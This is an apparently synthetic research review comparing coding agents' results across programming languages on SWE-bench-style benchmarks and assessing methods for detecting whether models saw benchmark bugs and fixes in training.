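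### SWE-bench Pro by language

SWE-bench Pro's public tasks are in Python, JavaScript, TypeScript and Go. In the 2025 runs by Deng and colleagues, most models did better in Go and Python, where some resolved more than 30% of tasks. Results in JavaScript and TypeScript ranged from almost zero to over 30%, depending on the model. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark has too little Java, C++ and Rust, so it is a poor guide for a company like Google, where Java and C++ are among the main languages.

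He and Roy (2026), in *SWE-Adept*, later tested 200 of the public tasks and found Go to be the hardest of the four languages. Their scaffold, also called SWE-Adept, first searches for the functions that need to change and then tries to repair them. These are its results with Claude Sonnet 4.5:

| Language | Tasks | Right functions found | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 60 | 70.0% | 58.3% |
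| TypeScript | 20 | 57.5% | 45.0% |
| JavaScript | 60 | 63.3% | 44.2% |
| Go | 60 | 58.3% | 32.5% |

Go also came last with GPT-5.2 and with the two other scaffolds for which He and Roy report results by language. It had been among the easiest languages in earlier runs of the same benchmark. The different models, spending limits or choice of tasks could each explain the change.

Much of the trouble with Go seems to come from writing the repair. In the table, the gap between Python and Go is 12 points for finding the right functions but 26 points for resolving the task.

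The 26-point gap is less certain than it looks because the public set has only 11 repositories for four languages, or fewer than three per language on average. One difficult Go project could therefore make the whole language look hard. If the tasks were independent, the gap's margin of error would be about 17 points. If we assume three repositories for each group of 60 tasks and a correlation of 0.1 between tasks from the same repository, the margin grows to about 29 points, which is larger than the gap.

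### Multilingual benchmarks disagree about the order

Newer benchmarks cover more languages, but their difficulty rankings differ. Java was the easiest language in *RepoLaunch* (2026), which automates building projects for testing, and in *SWE-Nexus* (2026), which assembles tasks from test runs. It was the hardest in *APEX-SWE* (2026), which compares languages on 100 fault-diagnosis tasks, and in *LoLBench* (2026), which tests larger development work. Rust was the hardest language in *RepoLaunch* but the easiest for an agent that *SWE-Trail* (2026) trained and tested on the SWE-bench Multilingual benchmark.

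| Source | Measure | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| *APEX-SWE* | Tasks solved | Python, 27.3% | Java, 10.0% |
| *RepoLaunch* | Tasks solved | Java | Rust |
| *LoLBench* | Target tests passed | C and C++, 48.5% | Java, 6.0% |
| *SWE-Nexus* | Tasks solved | Java, 37.1% | JavaScript, 12.7% |
| *SWE-Trail* | Tasks solved | Rust, 75.2% | Go, 37.3% |

If some languages were much harder for models in general, these rankings should agree more. They could differ partly because they come from different models and partly because there are few tasks per language. *APEX-SWE* has ten Java tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual has 12 C++ tasks, so a single task changes the C++ score by more than eight percentage points.

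The ranking of languages can also depend on the measure. In *LoLBench*, agents passed 48.5% of the target tests in C and C++ and 31.7% in Python. But the best agent fully resolved 32% of the Python tasks, while no agent fully resolved more than 14.3% of the C and C++ tasks.

The evidence for a general advantage is strongest for Python. It came first in He and Roy's test and in *APEX-SWE*. *Multi-SWT-Bench* (2026) measured a related task, writing a test that reproduces a reported bug. Python was the only language with a success rate above the overall rate in all 12 combinations of model and method.

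The mix of languages in a benchmark can also change which model scores highest. With the Claude Code agent, Claude Opus 4.8 resolved the most *SWE-Nexus* tasks in Go, Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, but GPT-5.5 led in Java and Kotlin. A benchmark with more Java and Kotlin tasks would favour GPT-5.5.

SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks from 42 repositories, according to the SWE-bench leaderboard page, and none of the tasks are in Python. Claude Fable 5.2 resolved 96.6% of them in November 2026, according to Anthropic figures listed on LLM Reference's *SWE-bench Multilingual* page. That leaves about ten unresolved tasks across nine languages, too few to show which languages are harder for the model.

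ByteDance's *Multi-SWE-bench* (2025) has 1,632 tasks in seven languages, again without Python. Its 68 annotators selected the tasks from 2,456 candidates. The best score on LLM Stats' *Multi-SWE-Bench* page is 52.7%, by MiniMax M2.7, but the page lists only six models and no recent one from Anthropic or OpenAI. The gap between 52.7% and 96.6% therefore reflects different models as well as different tasks. For similar reasons, Jiang and colleagues advise against comparing absolute scores across benchmark families, though they consider the relative rankings of models useful.

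One technical fault gave languages other than Python an unfair advantage. In *Claw-SWE-Bench*, Zheng, Han and colleagues (2026) report that the project histories in SWE-bench Multilingual's test environments contained the developers' later fixes, because the software that built the environments removed later history only from Python projects. After the researchers removed it from the other projects, none of the eight models they tested scored higher, and Claude Opus 4.7 lost 8 points. Comparing a model's original Multilingual score with its score on the all-Python SWE-bench Verified would therefore have understated its advantage in Python.

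### Compilers, builds and the choice of projects

A compiler can help an agent by reporting mistakes before any test runs, but it can also slow the agent down because the program will not run until they are all fixed. *Evaluating and Improving Automated Repository-Level Rust Issue Resolution with LLM-based Agents* (2026) reports that OpenHands, an open-source agent, hit an average of three compilation errors per task. Each error takes steps to fix, but some would have become hidden bugs in a language with fewer checks.

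*APEX-SWE* argues that agents do well in Python because they can run imperfect code and learn from the errors, while TypeScript's strict type checks interrupt this process. But type checks alone can't explain why models solved fewer of the tasks in TypeScript (12%) than in Go and C++ (about 20% each), because those languages also check types before a program runs.

In *SWE-Compass* (2025), agents scored higher in Java, Kotlin and JavaScript than in C, C++, Rust and Go. The paper attributes the higher scores to predictable build tools and clear error messages. This is plausible, but it does not explain why agents did so badly in Java elsewhere.

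A compiler can help a model fix a patch only if the model sees the compiler's error messages. Sun and colleagues' models never saw them, so a patch that failed to compile was a failed attempt.

Build difficulty affects scores in two ways. Slow builds use up an agent's time. Zheng and colleagues allow one hour per task, so an agent working on a project that takes ten minutes to build could test at most six versions of its repair. Difficult builds also keep projects out of benchmarks, as happened to most of the Java repositories that Silva and colleagues tried. If even fewer C++ projects are included, those that remain may be unusually tidy, which would hide some of the difficulty of repairing C++ code.

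Scaffold design may also favour Python, since researchers developed many scaffolds on Python benchmarks. *Unlocking Model Potentials Through Adaptive Multi-Agent Scaffolding for Efficient Issue Resolution* (2026) gives this as the likely reason its scaffold brought larger gains in other languages on SWE-bench Pro. He and Roy's results fit this explanation less well, because with Claude Sonnet 4.5 their scaffold beat an older one by almost 7 points in Python but by less than 2 in Go.

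The best-supported explanation for the disagreements between benchmarks is that they use different projects. All the Java tasks in *APEX-SWE* come from one publishing platform, Halo, whose code handles requests in an unusual style that confused the models. The 10% result for Java may therefore reflect the difficulty of Halo more than that of Java. *SWE-Compass* likewise attributes Python's middling score partly to the many difficult Python bugs it took from existing benchmarks.

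### Languages with little public code

Models learn a language from examples, so they should do worse in languages with little public code. *RepoLaunch* suggests this as a reason for its ranking, but results from the common languages support it only weakly. Java has plenty of public code and still came last on two benchmarks. In *SWE-Trail*, the agent's largest gain over a comparison version was in C, although only three of the 300 issues used to collect its training examples were in C. The underlying model had presumably seen a lot of C already.

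AgentScript, Salesforce's language for building chatbots, is almost absent from public code, so it makes a stronger test. A program lists the topics a chatbot may discuss, the actions it may take and the rules it must follow. *AgentScript-Eval* (2026) has 100 tasks: 30 involve writing a program from a description, 40 repairing a faulty one and 30 improving a working one. The researchers created the repair tasks by inserting faults into working programs, typically three in each. A task counts as solved only if the program compiles and passes every scripted conversation.

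The best of five models, Claude Opus 4.8, solved 25% of the tasks without tools or examples. No model wrote a working program from a description, probably because the prompt showed none of the language's syntax. The other two kinds of task included a program to imitate. The table shows how Opus 4.8's results changed with more help.

| Help given | Programs that compiled | All tasks solved | Faulty programs repaired |
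|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Two example programs | 60% | 21% | 15.0% |
| Compiler and the task's own tests | 64% | 33% | 25.0% |
| Same, plus the best written guidance | 98% | 37% | 45.0% |

With a compiler and good guidance, the model learned to write valid AgentScript almost every time. Most of its programs still behaved wrongly, even though, unlike agents on SWE-bench, it could run the tests that would grade it. This is partly because AgentScript's settings look like ordinary English but have exact effects. For example, one setting makes a chatbot ask for confirmation before it looks something up. The program compiles whether or not this setting is correct, so the compiler cannot catch the mistake.

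The 22.5% repair rate cannot be attributed entirely to unfamiliarity with the language, because the model also had to find several faults in one program without running it, and the researchers did not test equivalent programs in a common language. The low compile rate is better evidence of unfamiliarity, since most programs written by a model that knew the syntax should compile.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) compared six agents on mainstream coding benchmarks and on four obscure languages. The agents' scores differed much more on the obscure languages. A company with its own in-house language could therefore find large differences between agents whose SWE-bench scores are nearly the same.

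## How can one tell whether a model has seen the bugs before?

Evaluators can often tell whether a model trained on the project a bug comes from, but rarely whether it trained on the fix. Finding the fix in the training data would prove that it did, but few AI companies publish that data. For most models, evaluators have to infer exposure from how the model handles the code, or by comparing the dates of the fix and the training data. These methods often give conflicting results, especially for Defects4J.

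### Searching the training data for copies

StarCoder is one of the few capable code models with public training data. Its code comes from The Stack, a collection of public GitHub repositories. Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025), in *LessLeak-Bench*, searched this data for items from 83 software engineering benchmarks. They looked for *near-duplicates*, texts that are the same apart from small differences, in four steps:

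1. They split every benchmark item and every training file into overlapping sequences of two *tokens*, which are words, symbols or pieces of words. For example, `return a + b` contains three such sequences: "return a", "a +" and "+ b".
2. They condensed each set of sequences into a short list of numbers. Similar texts get similar lists, so a computer can quickly pick out likely matches among 1.7 trillion pairs.
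3. They calculated the *Jaccard similarity* of each likely match and flagged pairs that reached 0.7.
4. Two people read each flagged pair and decided whether it was a real duplicate, with a third person settling disagreements.

The formula in the third step is:

Jaccard similarity = sequences that occur in both texts ÷ sequences that occur in either text

The lines `return a + b` and `return a - b` share one of their five distinct two-token sequences, so their similarity is 0.2. Human reviewers confirmed only 1,950 of about 6,700 flagged pairs.

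On average, 4.8% of the items in a Python benchmark had a copy in the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C and C++. Two benchmarks account for most of this difference. Without QuixBugs, the Python average falls to 2.0%. Without BigCloneBench, a collection of duplicated code, the Java average falls to 0.7%. The table shows the results for several bug datasets.

| Dataset | Items | Items with a copy in StarCoder's training data |
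|---|---|---|
| QuixBugs (Python) | 40 | 40 (100%) |
| BugsInPy (Python projects) | 501 | 55 (11.0%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 53 (10.6%) |
| Defects4J | 483 | 2 (0.4%) |
| ConDefects | about 2,860 | 8 (0.3%) |
| Refactory (student programs in Python) | about 4,390 | 7 (0.2%) |
| GitBug-Java | 199 | 0 |

QuixBugs had a leakage rate of 100% because someone had copied the whole benchmark into a GitHub repository that ended up in The Stack. The average rate across the nine program repair datasets was 12.5%, or 1.5% without QuixBugs.

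The figure for Defects4J is probably far too low. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) found 71.8% of Defects4J fixes in The Stack v2, a later and larger version of the collection. The later date probably explains little of the difference, because most of the fixes are more than ten years old. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found that 80% of the repositories in an older release of Defects4J were already in the first version of The Stack.

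A more likely reason is that the search compared texts of very different lengths. Zhou and colleagues checked 483 bugs, which is also the number of single-function bugs in Defects4J, so each item was probably one function. The training data consists of whole files. If a function has 100 different two-token sequences and a file containing an exact copy of it has 1,000, their similarity is 0.1, far below the threshold.

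Student and contest programs usually fill a whole file, so this method is much more likely to find copies of them. It can therefore make small-program bugs look more contaminated than large-project bugs even when a model has seen both equally often. A confirmed copy shows that the text was in the training data, but it doesn't show that the model can reproduce it.

### Negative log-likelihood

If a model's training data is secret but its weights are public, evaluators can measure how well it predicts the code. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The *negative log-likelihood* summarises the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

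negative log-likelihood = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*(token *i* | all earlier tokens)

Here *N* is the number of tokens. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 to three successive tokens, the result is 0.34. A perfectly predicted text would score 0. Text that appeared many times in the training data tends to have a low value, but so does routine code.

Ramos and colleagues made the main early measurement in November 2024, with nine open models. They took the repaired files from each bug dataset, removed those that largely overlapped, and ran the rest through each model in overlapping chunks. For comparison, they sampled 250 Java and 250 Python files from 2024 repositories, after filtering out code that also appeared in older ones. The table gives average negative log-likelihoods for five of the models.

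| Code | CodeGen-6B | CodeLlama-7B | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects4J (Java) | 0.15 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| GitBug-Java | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.67 |
| New Java repositories | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.03 |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| SWE-bench Lite (Python) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| New Python repositories | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
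| BugsCpp (C and C++) | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

CodeGen-6B, a Salesforce model whose training data ends in 2022, scored 0.15 on Defects4J and 0.85 on new Java code. This means it typically gave the correct next token a probability of 86% in Defects4J files and 43% in new ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, scored 0.68 and 1.08, which correspond to 51% and 34%.

Ramos and colleagues conclude that newer models trained on more data memorise less. That fits the Llama models better than it fits Google's Gemma 2 27B, also from 2024, which scored 0.38 on Defects4J and 0.90 on new Java code. Scores from different model families are not directly comparable, because each family divides text into tokens differently, but the gap between Gemma's two scores is wide.

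Memorised fixes cannot explain all of these gaps. The fixes in GitBug-Java date from 2023, after CodeGen's training cutoff, yet CodeGen scored 0.58 on those files compared with 0.85 on the new Java code. It may have trained on earlier versions of the same files, or the projects in GitBug-Java may contain more conventional code. The new code is also an imperfect baseline, since Llama 3.1 8B predicted the new Python files better than those in SWE-bench Lite, although it was much less likely to have seen them.

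Another weakness is that a fix usually changes only a few lines of a file, so a model that trained on the buggy version would predict the rest of the repaired file just as well. Wu, He and colleagues give an example from the astronomy library Astropy, where the fix replaces the value `1` with the variable `right` and barely changes the code's score.

Two studies checked the method against known training data. In one, Zhou and colleagues assembled 1,300 benchmark items, half of which had a copy in StarCoder's data. They ranked the items by *perplexity*, which is *e* raised to the power of the negative log-likelihood, and treated those with the lowest values as seen. Only 40% to 50% of those items were in the data, so the method did no better than guessing.

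Wu, He and colleagues tested separately whether the method could detect a project and whether it could detect a fix. They used a measure called AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen seen item scores as more familiar than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. For StarCoder2, a successor to StarCoder that trained on The Stack v2, the results were:

| Dataset | Detecting the project | Detecting the fix |
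|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.77 | 0.47 |

A low negative log-likelihood is reasonable evidence that a model was trained on a project's code, but almost no evidence that the training data included a particular fix.

### Completing five-token sequences

Ramos and colleagues also measured how often models reproduce code exactly. They chose five evenly spaced points in each chunk of a file, gave the model the preceding code, and had it write the next five tokens. An attempt succeeds only if all five are right:

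five-token accuracy = exact matches ÷ attempts

CodeGen-6B scored 0.82 on Defects4J and 0.48 on new Java code, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.44 and 0.38. When CodeGen was given the start of a function from the repaired file for the Defects4J bug Lang-39, it wrote the next 12 lines exactly as the developers had, including the comments. A long match like this is much stronger evidence of memorisation than an average score, because a model is very unlikely to guess the wording of a developer's comments.

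The average needs a baseline because much code is routine. Across the nine models, accuracy on the new repositories averaged 47% for Java and 48% for Python. A score of 50% may therefore show only that the model has learned the language.

Because the test requires an exact match, it can also give a low score to a model that has memorised a program but formats it differently. On a file from the web framework FastAPI, Llama 3.1 70B's attempt counted as a failure because it put a line break in the middle of `__init__(self,`, even though this made no difference to the program.

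Like negative log-likelihood, the test has the weakness that it covers whole files, and most of the sampled points are far from the fix. Asking the model for the fix is more direct, and OpenAI found that models could reproduce reference fixes from SWE-bench Verified.

### Does familiarity explain CodeLlama's results?

Sun and colleagues found that CodeLlama-7B did better on Defects4J than on BugsCpp, possibly because it had seen more of the Java code in training. The figures from Ramos and colleagues allow a rough check on this result.

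| CodeLlama-7B | Defects4J | BugsCpp |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Five-token accuracy | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Bugs fixed | 15.3% | 4.7% |

The model found the two sets about equally familiar, so familiarity measured this way does not explain the gap in repair rates.

But such values are hard to compare across languages, because some languages are more predictable than others even in code that a model has never seen. CodeLlama scored 0.77 on new Java code and 0.58 on new Python code. Its score on Defects4J is 0.33 below the Java baseline, but BugsCpp has no baseline because Ramos and colleagues collected no new C++ code. If CodeLlama scored 0.75 on new C++ code, BugsCpp would be as familiar to it as Defects4J is. If it scored 0.45, it would have hardly any special familiarity with BugsCpp, and exposure could still explain part of the gap.

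The two studies also selected bugs differently. Ramos and colleagues measured whole files from 438 Defects4J bugs and 209 BugsCpp bugs, while Sun and colleagues tested only single-function repairs. The check rules out the simple explanation that CodeLlama could predict the Java files much better, but it can't show how many individual fixes the model remembered from each set.

### Preference for the buggy or the fixed version

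Comparing the buggy and fixed versions of the same line requires no separate baseline, since both share the same language, project and surrounding code. *Model See, Model Do?* (Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for 16,899 single-statement bugs from open-source Java projects.

The researchers first checked whether the buggy and fixed versions in each pair were in The Stack v2. Searching 68 terabytes of code directly would be slow, so they used a compact index that records a 50-character sequence at every 50th position in each file, ignoring spaces and line breaks. Any copied passage of at least 99 characters must contain one complete recorded sequence, so they extended shorter statements to 99 characters with code from both sides. The data contained neither version for 67% of the pairs, only the fix for 14%, only the bug for 7%, and both for 13%.

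Next, they gave each model the code before the line and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the tokens of each version. The version with the better score counts as the model's preference, but several methods can combine the probabilities into a score. The table shows how often StarCoder2-7B preferred the fix according to two of these methods.

| In the training data | Fix preferred, by perplexity | Fix preferred, by lowest token probability |
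|---|---|---|
| Only the fix | 62% | 68% |
| Only the bug | 44% | 78% |
| Both | 51% | 73% |
| Neither | 57% | 76% |

The model tends to prefer the version it trained on when preference is measured by perplexity. When preference is measured by the probability of the least likely token in the line, the model prefers the fix in every group, and does so most often when it trained only on the bug. An evaluator who used only the second measure would find no sign that training on a version makes the model prefer it.

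Perplexity is also a poor way to tell whether a model has seen a particular bug. The only-fix and only-bug groups in this comparison are the same size, so a guess would be right 50% of the time. If the model assigns lower perplexity to the buggy version of a pair from either group, the chance that it trained only on that version is about 60%.

The researchers also had the models write each line themselves, five times. The models wrote the buggy version much more often than the fix in all four groups. The difference was largest when only the bug was in the training data. Training only on the fix helped very little.

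*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) found a similar tendency when seven models were given code from Defects4J up to the point of the bug and had to complete it. On average, 44% of the models' mistakes were identical to the original bug, and for GPT-4o the figure was 83%. These matches do not prove memorisation, because the models in Al-Kaswan and colleagues' study also repeated bugs that the index had not found in the training data. Some bugs are natural mistakes that a programmer and a model can make independently.

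The index can also put a pair in the wrong group. It may miss a copy in which someone renamed a variable near the bug. If the matching 50 characters don't include the part of the line that the fix changed, both versions count as seen. The groups also differ in how long their bugs lasted before someone fixed them, with an average of 14,152 commits in the only-bug group and 4,735 for pairs with neither version in the data. Models may repeat long-lived bugs more often partly because those bugs are harder to notice.

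### Sensitivity to renamed variables

A model that understands a program should still be able to repair it after its variables are renamed, but one that has memorised it might not. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, used this idea to estimate *memorisation advantage*, the difference between a model's performance on material it has seen and on similar material it has not.

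They gave eight open models buggy programs with more and more of the variables renamed at random. The models answered three times at each level of renaming, and the researchers averaged the scores. Sensitivity is the largest drop from one level to the next:

sensitivity = maximum over *j* of (*m*ⱼ − *m*ⱼ₊₁)

where *m*ⱼ is the average score at level *j*. If the scores are 0.90, 0.85, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.30, the sensitivity is 0.45, from the drop between the second and third levels. This differs from rewriting programs to see how far a repair rate falls, because it measures how abruptly the answers get worse.

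Sensitivity was 0.2 to 0.4 on Defects4J and 0.5 to 0.8 on the other two repair datasets, QuixBugs and ConDefects. Djiré and colleagues argue that the low values cast doubt on the common concern that Defects4J is contaminated.

That conclusion is doubtful, because low sensitivity can also result from heavy exposure. According to the paper, a model that has trained on many copies of a program may recognise it even after some changes. This could plausibly have happened with Defects4J, which consists of popular libraries that other projects often copy. Heavy exposure would also explain both the low sensitivity and the low negative log-likelihood that Ramos and colleagues measured.

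High sensitivity to renaming is ambiguous too, since a model may fail on a renamed program because it never understood the original well. Zhou and colleagues found copies of every QuixBugs program but only 0.3% of ConDefects items in StarCoder's training data, yet sensitivity was high on both datasets. The paper attributes the high ConDefects values to bugs that span several functions, but each ConDefects bug lies in a single statement. A simpler possible explanation is that short contest programs contain few clues to their purpose apart from variable names.

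### Inferring exposure from project history

Training data and full token probabilities are unavailable for most leading models, but BenchChecker, a tool from Wu, He and colleagues, needs only a model's written answers, its training cutoff and the project's public history. It first tests whether the model was trained on the project, then checks whether the project's code contained the fix at the cutoff.

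For the first test, BenchChecker looks for words that recur in the project but are rare elsewhere and hard to guess from the context. It gives the model the code before such a word and counts a hit if the model produces the word. The number of hits then goes into a standard statistical test:

*p*-value = Σ from *i* = *k* to *n* of C(*n*, *i*) × *P*₀ⁱ × (1 − *P*₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *k* is the number of hits, *P*₀ is the hit rate expected for an unseen project, and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* attempts out of *n*. If *P*₀ is 0.1, a model that has not seen the project should get about two hits in 20 attempts. It would get six or more only about 1% of the time, so six hits would be good evidence that the model was trained on the project. The actual tool also gives more weight to words that are rarer and harder to guess.

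The second step compares the fix with the project's code just before the training cutoff. If the two are similar enough, the tool counts the fix as seen. If the comparison is unclear, the tool puts the pre-cutoff code into the buggy program and runs the benchmark's tests.

For StarCoder2, this procedure had an AUC of 0.95 on SWE-bench Verified and 0.85 on Defects4J, far better than negative log-likelihood. New projects that reused old code caused 90% of the first step's false alarms. The second step can miss a fix that developers later removed or rewrote, even when the training data includes an older copy of the project with that fix. About 10% of Defects4J fixes and 3% of SWE-bench Verified fixes are in The Stack v2 only in such older copies.

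Wu, He and colleagues also applied BenchChecker to closed models. The first step indicated that every closed model they analysed had trained on all the projects in SWE-bench Verified and in the Java part of Multi-SWE-bench. The verdict on each bug therefore depended on whether the fix was in the project's code at the cutoff. For Claude Sonnet 4, BenchChecker counted 326 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified fixes as seen. The model very probably had the opportunity to learn most of these fixes, but BenchChecker does not test how many it remembers.

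## How much does earlier exposure raise scores?

When researchers rewrite bugs from Defects4J or SWE-bench Verified without changing what the programs do, language models' success rates typically drop by 4 to 16 percentage points. Some of the drop is probably because the code is less familiar, but rewritten code can also be harder to work with, and the experiments only partly separate the two effects. Success rates drop more on newer bugs, but those bugs also differ in difficulty.

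### Overfitting before language models

Repair tools did unusually well on a familiar benchmark even before they could memorise it. In 2019, Durieux and Martinez ran 11 Java tools on 2,141 bugs from five datasets. None had learned from past fixes. Most either recombine code from the faulty program or search for a condition that would make its tests pass.

| Dataset | Bugs | Patched by at least one tool |
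|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 395 | 47.3% |
| QuixBugs | 40 | 30.0% |
| IntroClass-Java | 297 | 20.9% |
| Bugs.jar (8 Apache projects) | 1,158 | 14.9% |
| Bears (72 GitHub projects) | 251 | 10.0% |

Every tool patched a significantly larger share of the bugs in Defects4J than in the other four sets combined, so Durieux and Martinez conclude that the tools overfit Defects4J. The difference does not hold against each set separately, because two thirds of the bugs outside Defects4J come from Bugs.jar. For example, jMutRepair patched 5% of the bugs in Defects4J but 8% of those in IntroClass-Java.

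They think the most likely explanation is that developers had debugged and adjusted their tools on Defects4J. The dataset's trimmed fixes may also help the tools. For example, the faulty version of Closure-51 already contains a helper method, `isNegativeZero`, with part of the fix's logic. Defects4J may also have more bugs of the types these tools can repair.

The tools' crashes give some support to the idea that they were tuned to Defects4J. On average, 21% of attempts on Defects4J ended in an error, compared with 65% on Bugs.jar. Without the attempts that ended in an error, DynaMoth patched 20% of the bugs in both sets, so crashes account for the whole gap between its scores on the two sets. ARJA, however, still patched 22% on Defects4J and only 4% on Bugs.jar.

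Tuning and memorisation both raise scores on a familiar benchmark. Developers tune a system by adjusting its settings, prompts or error handling until it does well on the benchmark. A model memorises a fix, or the code around it, when training stores it in the model's parameters. Rewriting the code makes what the model memorised less useful but leaves most of the tuning in place, because the project still builds and runs its tests in the same way. Using bugs from projects that no benchmark has used before removes both advantages, but those bugs may be harder or easier than the old ones.

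### Rewriting a bug without changing it

In a rewriting test, researchers rename variables, as Djiré and colleagues did, but also change the program's structure while keeping its behaviour, including the bug. The faulty comparison in the carry program, `a % 10 + b % 10 > 10`, could become `10 < x % 10 + y % 10`. Both versions need the same correction, so a lower success rate on the rewritten one may be a sign that the model remembered the original.

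De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, applied this test to single-function bugs from Defects4J and GitBug-Java. They replaced names with synonyms, turned `for` loops into `while` loops, swapped the two sides of comparisons and made similar changes that people had rated as natural. They prompted each of seven models ten times with the original function and ten times with the rewritten one. Each prompt also included the function's documentation, a failing test and the error output. A prompt succeeded if it produced at least one patch that passed all the tests.

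The table shows results for Defects4J, counting only bugs that the model fixed at least once in their original form. The last column is a recalculation.

| Model | Bugs counted | Success, original | Success, rewritten | Fall | Share of successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 points | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 points | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 points | 10% |
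| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 points | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 points | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 points | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 points | 56% |

GPT-4o had the smallest fall, which the paper's abstract gives as 4.1% and its results table as 4.01 percentage points. Results for some individual bugs changed much more. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet fixed the bug Jsoup-15 in all ten attempts on the original code and in none on the rewritten code.

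De Koning and colleagues counted a bug only if the model fixed it at least once in ten prompts, which exaggerates some of these falls. A model with a 5% chance of fixing a bug on each prompt has a 40% chance of fixing it at least once in ten. Bugs of this kind that pass the filter will have an average success rate of 12.5% on the original code, but the rate will return to 5% on a second set of prompts, even if the code is unchanged. This could explain nearly all of StarCoder2's fall. With ten prompts, the average effect cannot exceed 10 points, so it does not explain all of Llama's fall, and it should be small for Claude, which fixed most of its bugs reliably. Prompting the models with the original code a second time would measure the effect directly.

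On GitBug-Java, whose bugs date from 2023, the researchers tested only the three closed models. Claude's success rate rose by 0.3 points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7. None of these changes is statistically significant. If exposure to Defects4J caused the falls on that dataset, we would expect no significant change on GitBug-Java. But the evidence is thin, because the results cover only 37 bugs for Claude, 17 for GPT-4o and 15 for GPT-4o-mini, too few to detect a fall of 4 or 5 points.

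The two OpenAI models and Claude could also have trained on the fixes in GitBug-Java. The dataset ends in October 2023, and the paper gives training cutoffs of October 2023 for the OpenAI models and about November 2023 for Claude. The comparison is therefore between old bugs with many copies online and newer bugs that probably have fewer.

### Memory or fragility?

A model can do worse on rewritten code without having memorised the original. For example, turning a flat chain of conditions into nested ones makes code harder to follow, and this was the change most consistently linked to lower success for Claude and GPT-4o. *HEJ-Robust* (Yang, 2026) uses the same kind of rewriting to measure robustness rather than memory, applying eight such changes to short exercise programs with hand-made bugs.

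In the table, the larger and more capable models lost the smallest share of their successes when the text changed. This fits fragility better than memory, because larger models generally memorise more of their training data and should lose more if memory explains the losses.

To separate the two explanations, De Koning and colleagues checked whether rewriting hurt a model's performance more on more familiar code, as measured by negative log-likelihood. If rewriting only made programs harder to read, there would be little reason to expect a larger effect in familiar files. They could run this check only on the four open models.

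Among the more familiar half of the bugs, greater familiarity tended to go with a larger fall. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.30 for Gemma 2, 0.22 for Mistral and 0.17 for Llama. It was 0.40 for StarCoder2, but there were so few bugs that this could be due to chance. For Gemma 2, many of the familiar bugs with large falls came from Lang and Math, two old and widely copied libraries.

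The correlation makes it more likely that familiarity contributes to the falls, but it is weak. Even Gemma 2's correlation of 0.30 accounts for only about 9% of the variation in the ranking of the falls. The relation also reverses for the least familiar code, where three of the four models again lost more, and memory can't explain those losses.

Arithmetic may also explain part of the correlation. A model's fix rate for a bug can fall by up to 90 points if it starts at 90%, but by only 10 if it starts at 10%. If models fix bugs in familiar files more often, their fix rates for those bugs can fall further, whatever the cause. Negative log-likelihood also detects exposure to a project far better than exposure to a fix, so the correlation is better evidence that knowing a project helps than that models recite fixes.

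### What Defects4J-Trans can show

The best-known rewritten benchmark is Defects4J-Trans, which Li, Jiang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Generalizability of LLMs in Automated Program Repair* (2025). They rewrote 438 single-function bugs from Defects4J and gave 11 open models 200 attempts at each bug in both versions. The average number of correct fixes fell by about half, from 78 (18% of the bugs) to 40 (9%).

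Their rewriting is less natural than De Koning and colleagues'. Besides renaming variables and changing loops, it inserts code that can never run, such as a block under `if (false)`, and turns conditions into double negatives, such as `if (!(!(condition)))`. Li and colleagues observed that models often edited this odd code instead of the real bug. A model that had never seen Defects4J could make the same mistake, so memorization does not explain all of the lost fixes.

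Li and colleagues do report one sign of memorization: larger versions of the same model lost a larger share of their fixes. DeepSeek-Coder lost 43% at 6.7 billion parameters and 52% at 33 billion, and OpenCodeInterpreter lost 52% and 57%. The researchers attribute this to larger models overfitting the original dataset. But the largest model in the study, with 34 billion parameters, lost the smallest share, 38%.

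With example repairs in the prompt, four of the models fixed an average of 75 original bugs and 32 rewritten ones. With the developers' bug report instead, they fixed an average of 68 rewritten bugs, so those bugs were still within their ability. That figure is not fairly comparable with the 75 for the original bugs, because the models never attempted the originals with bug reports.

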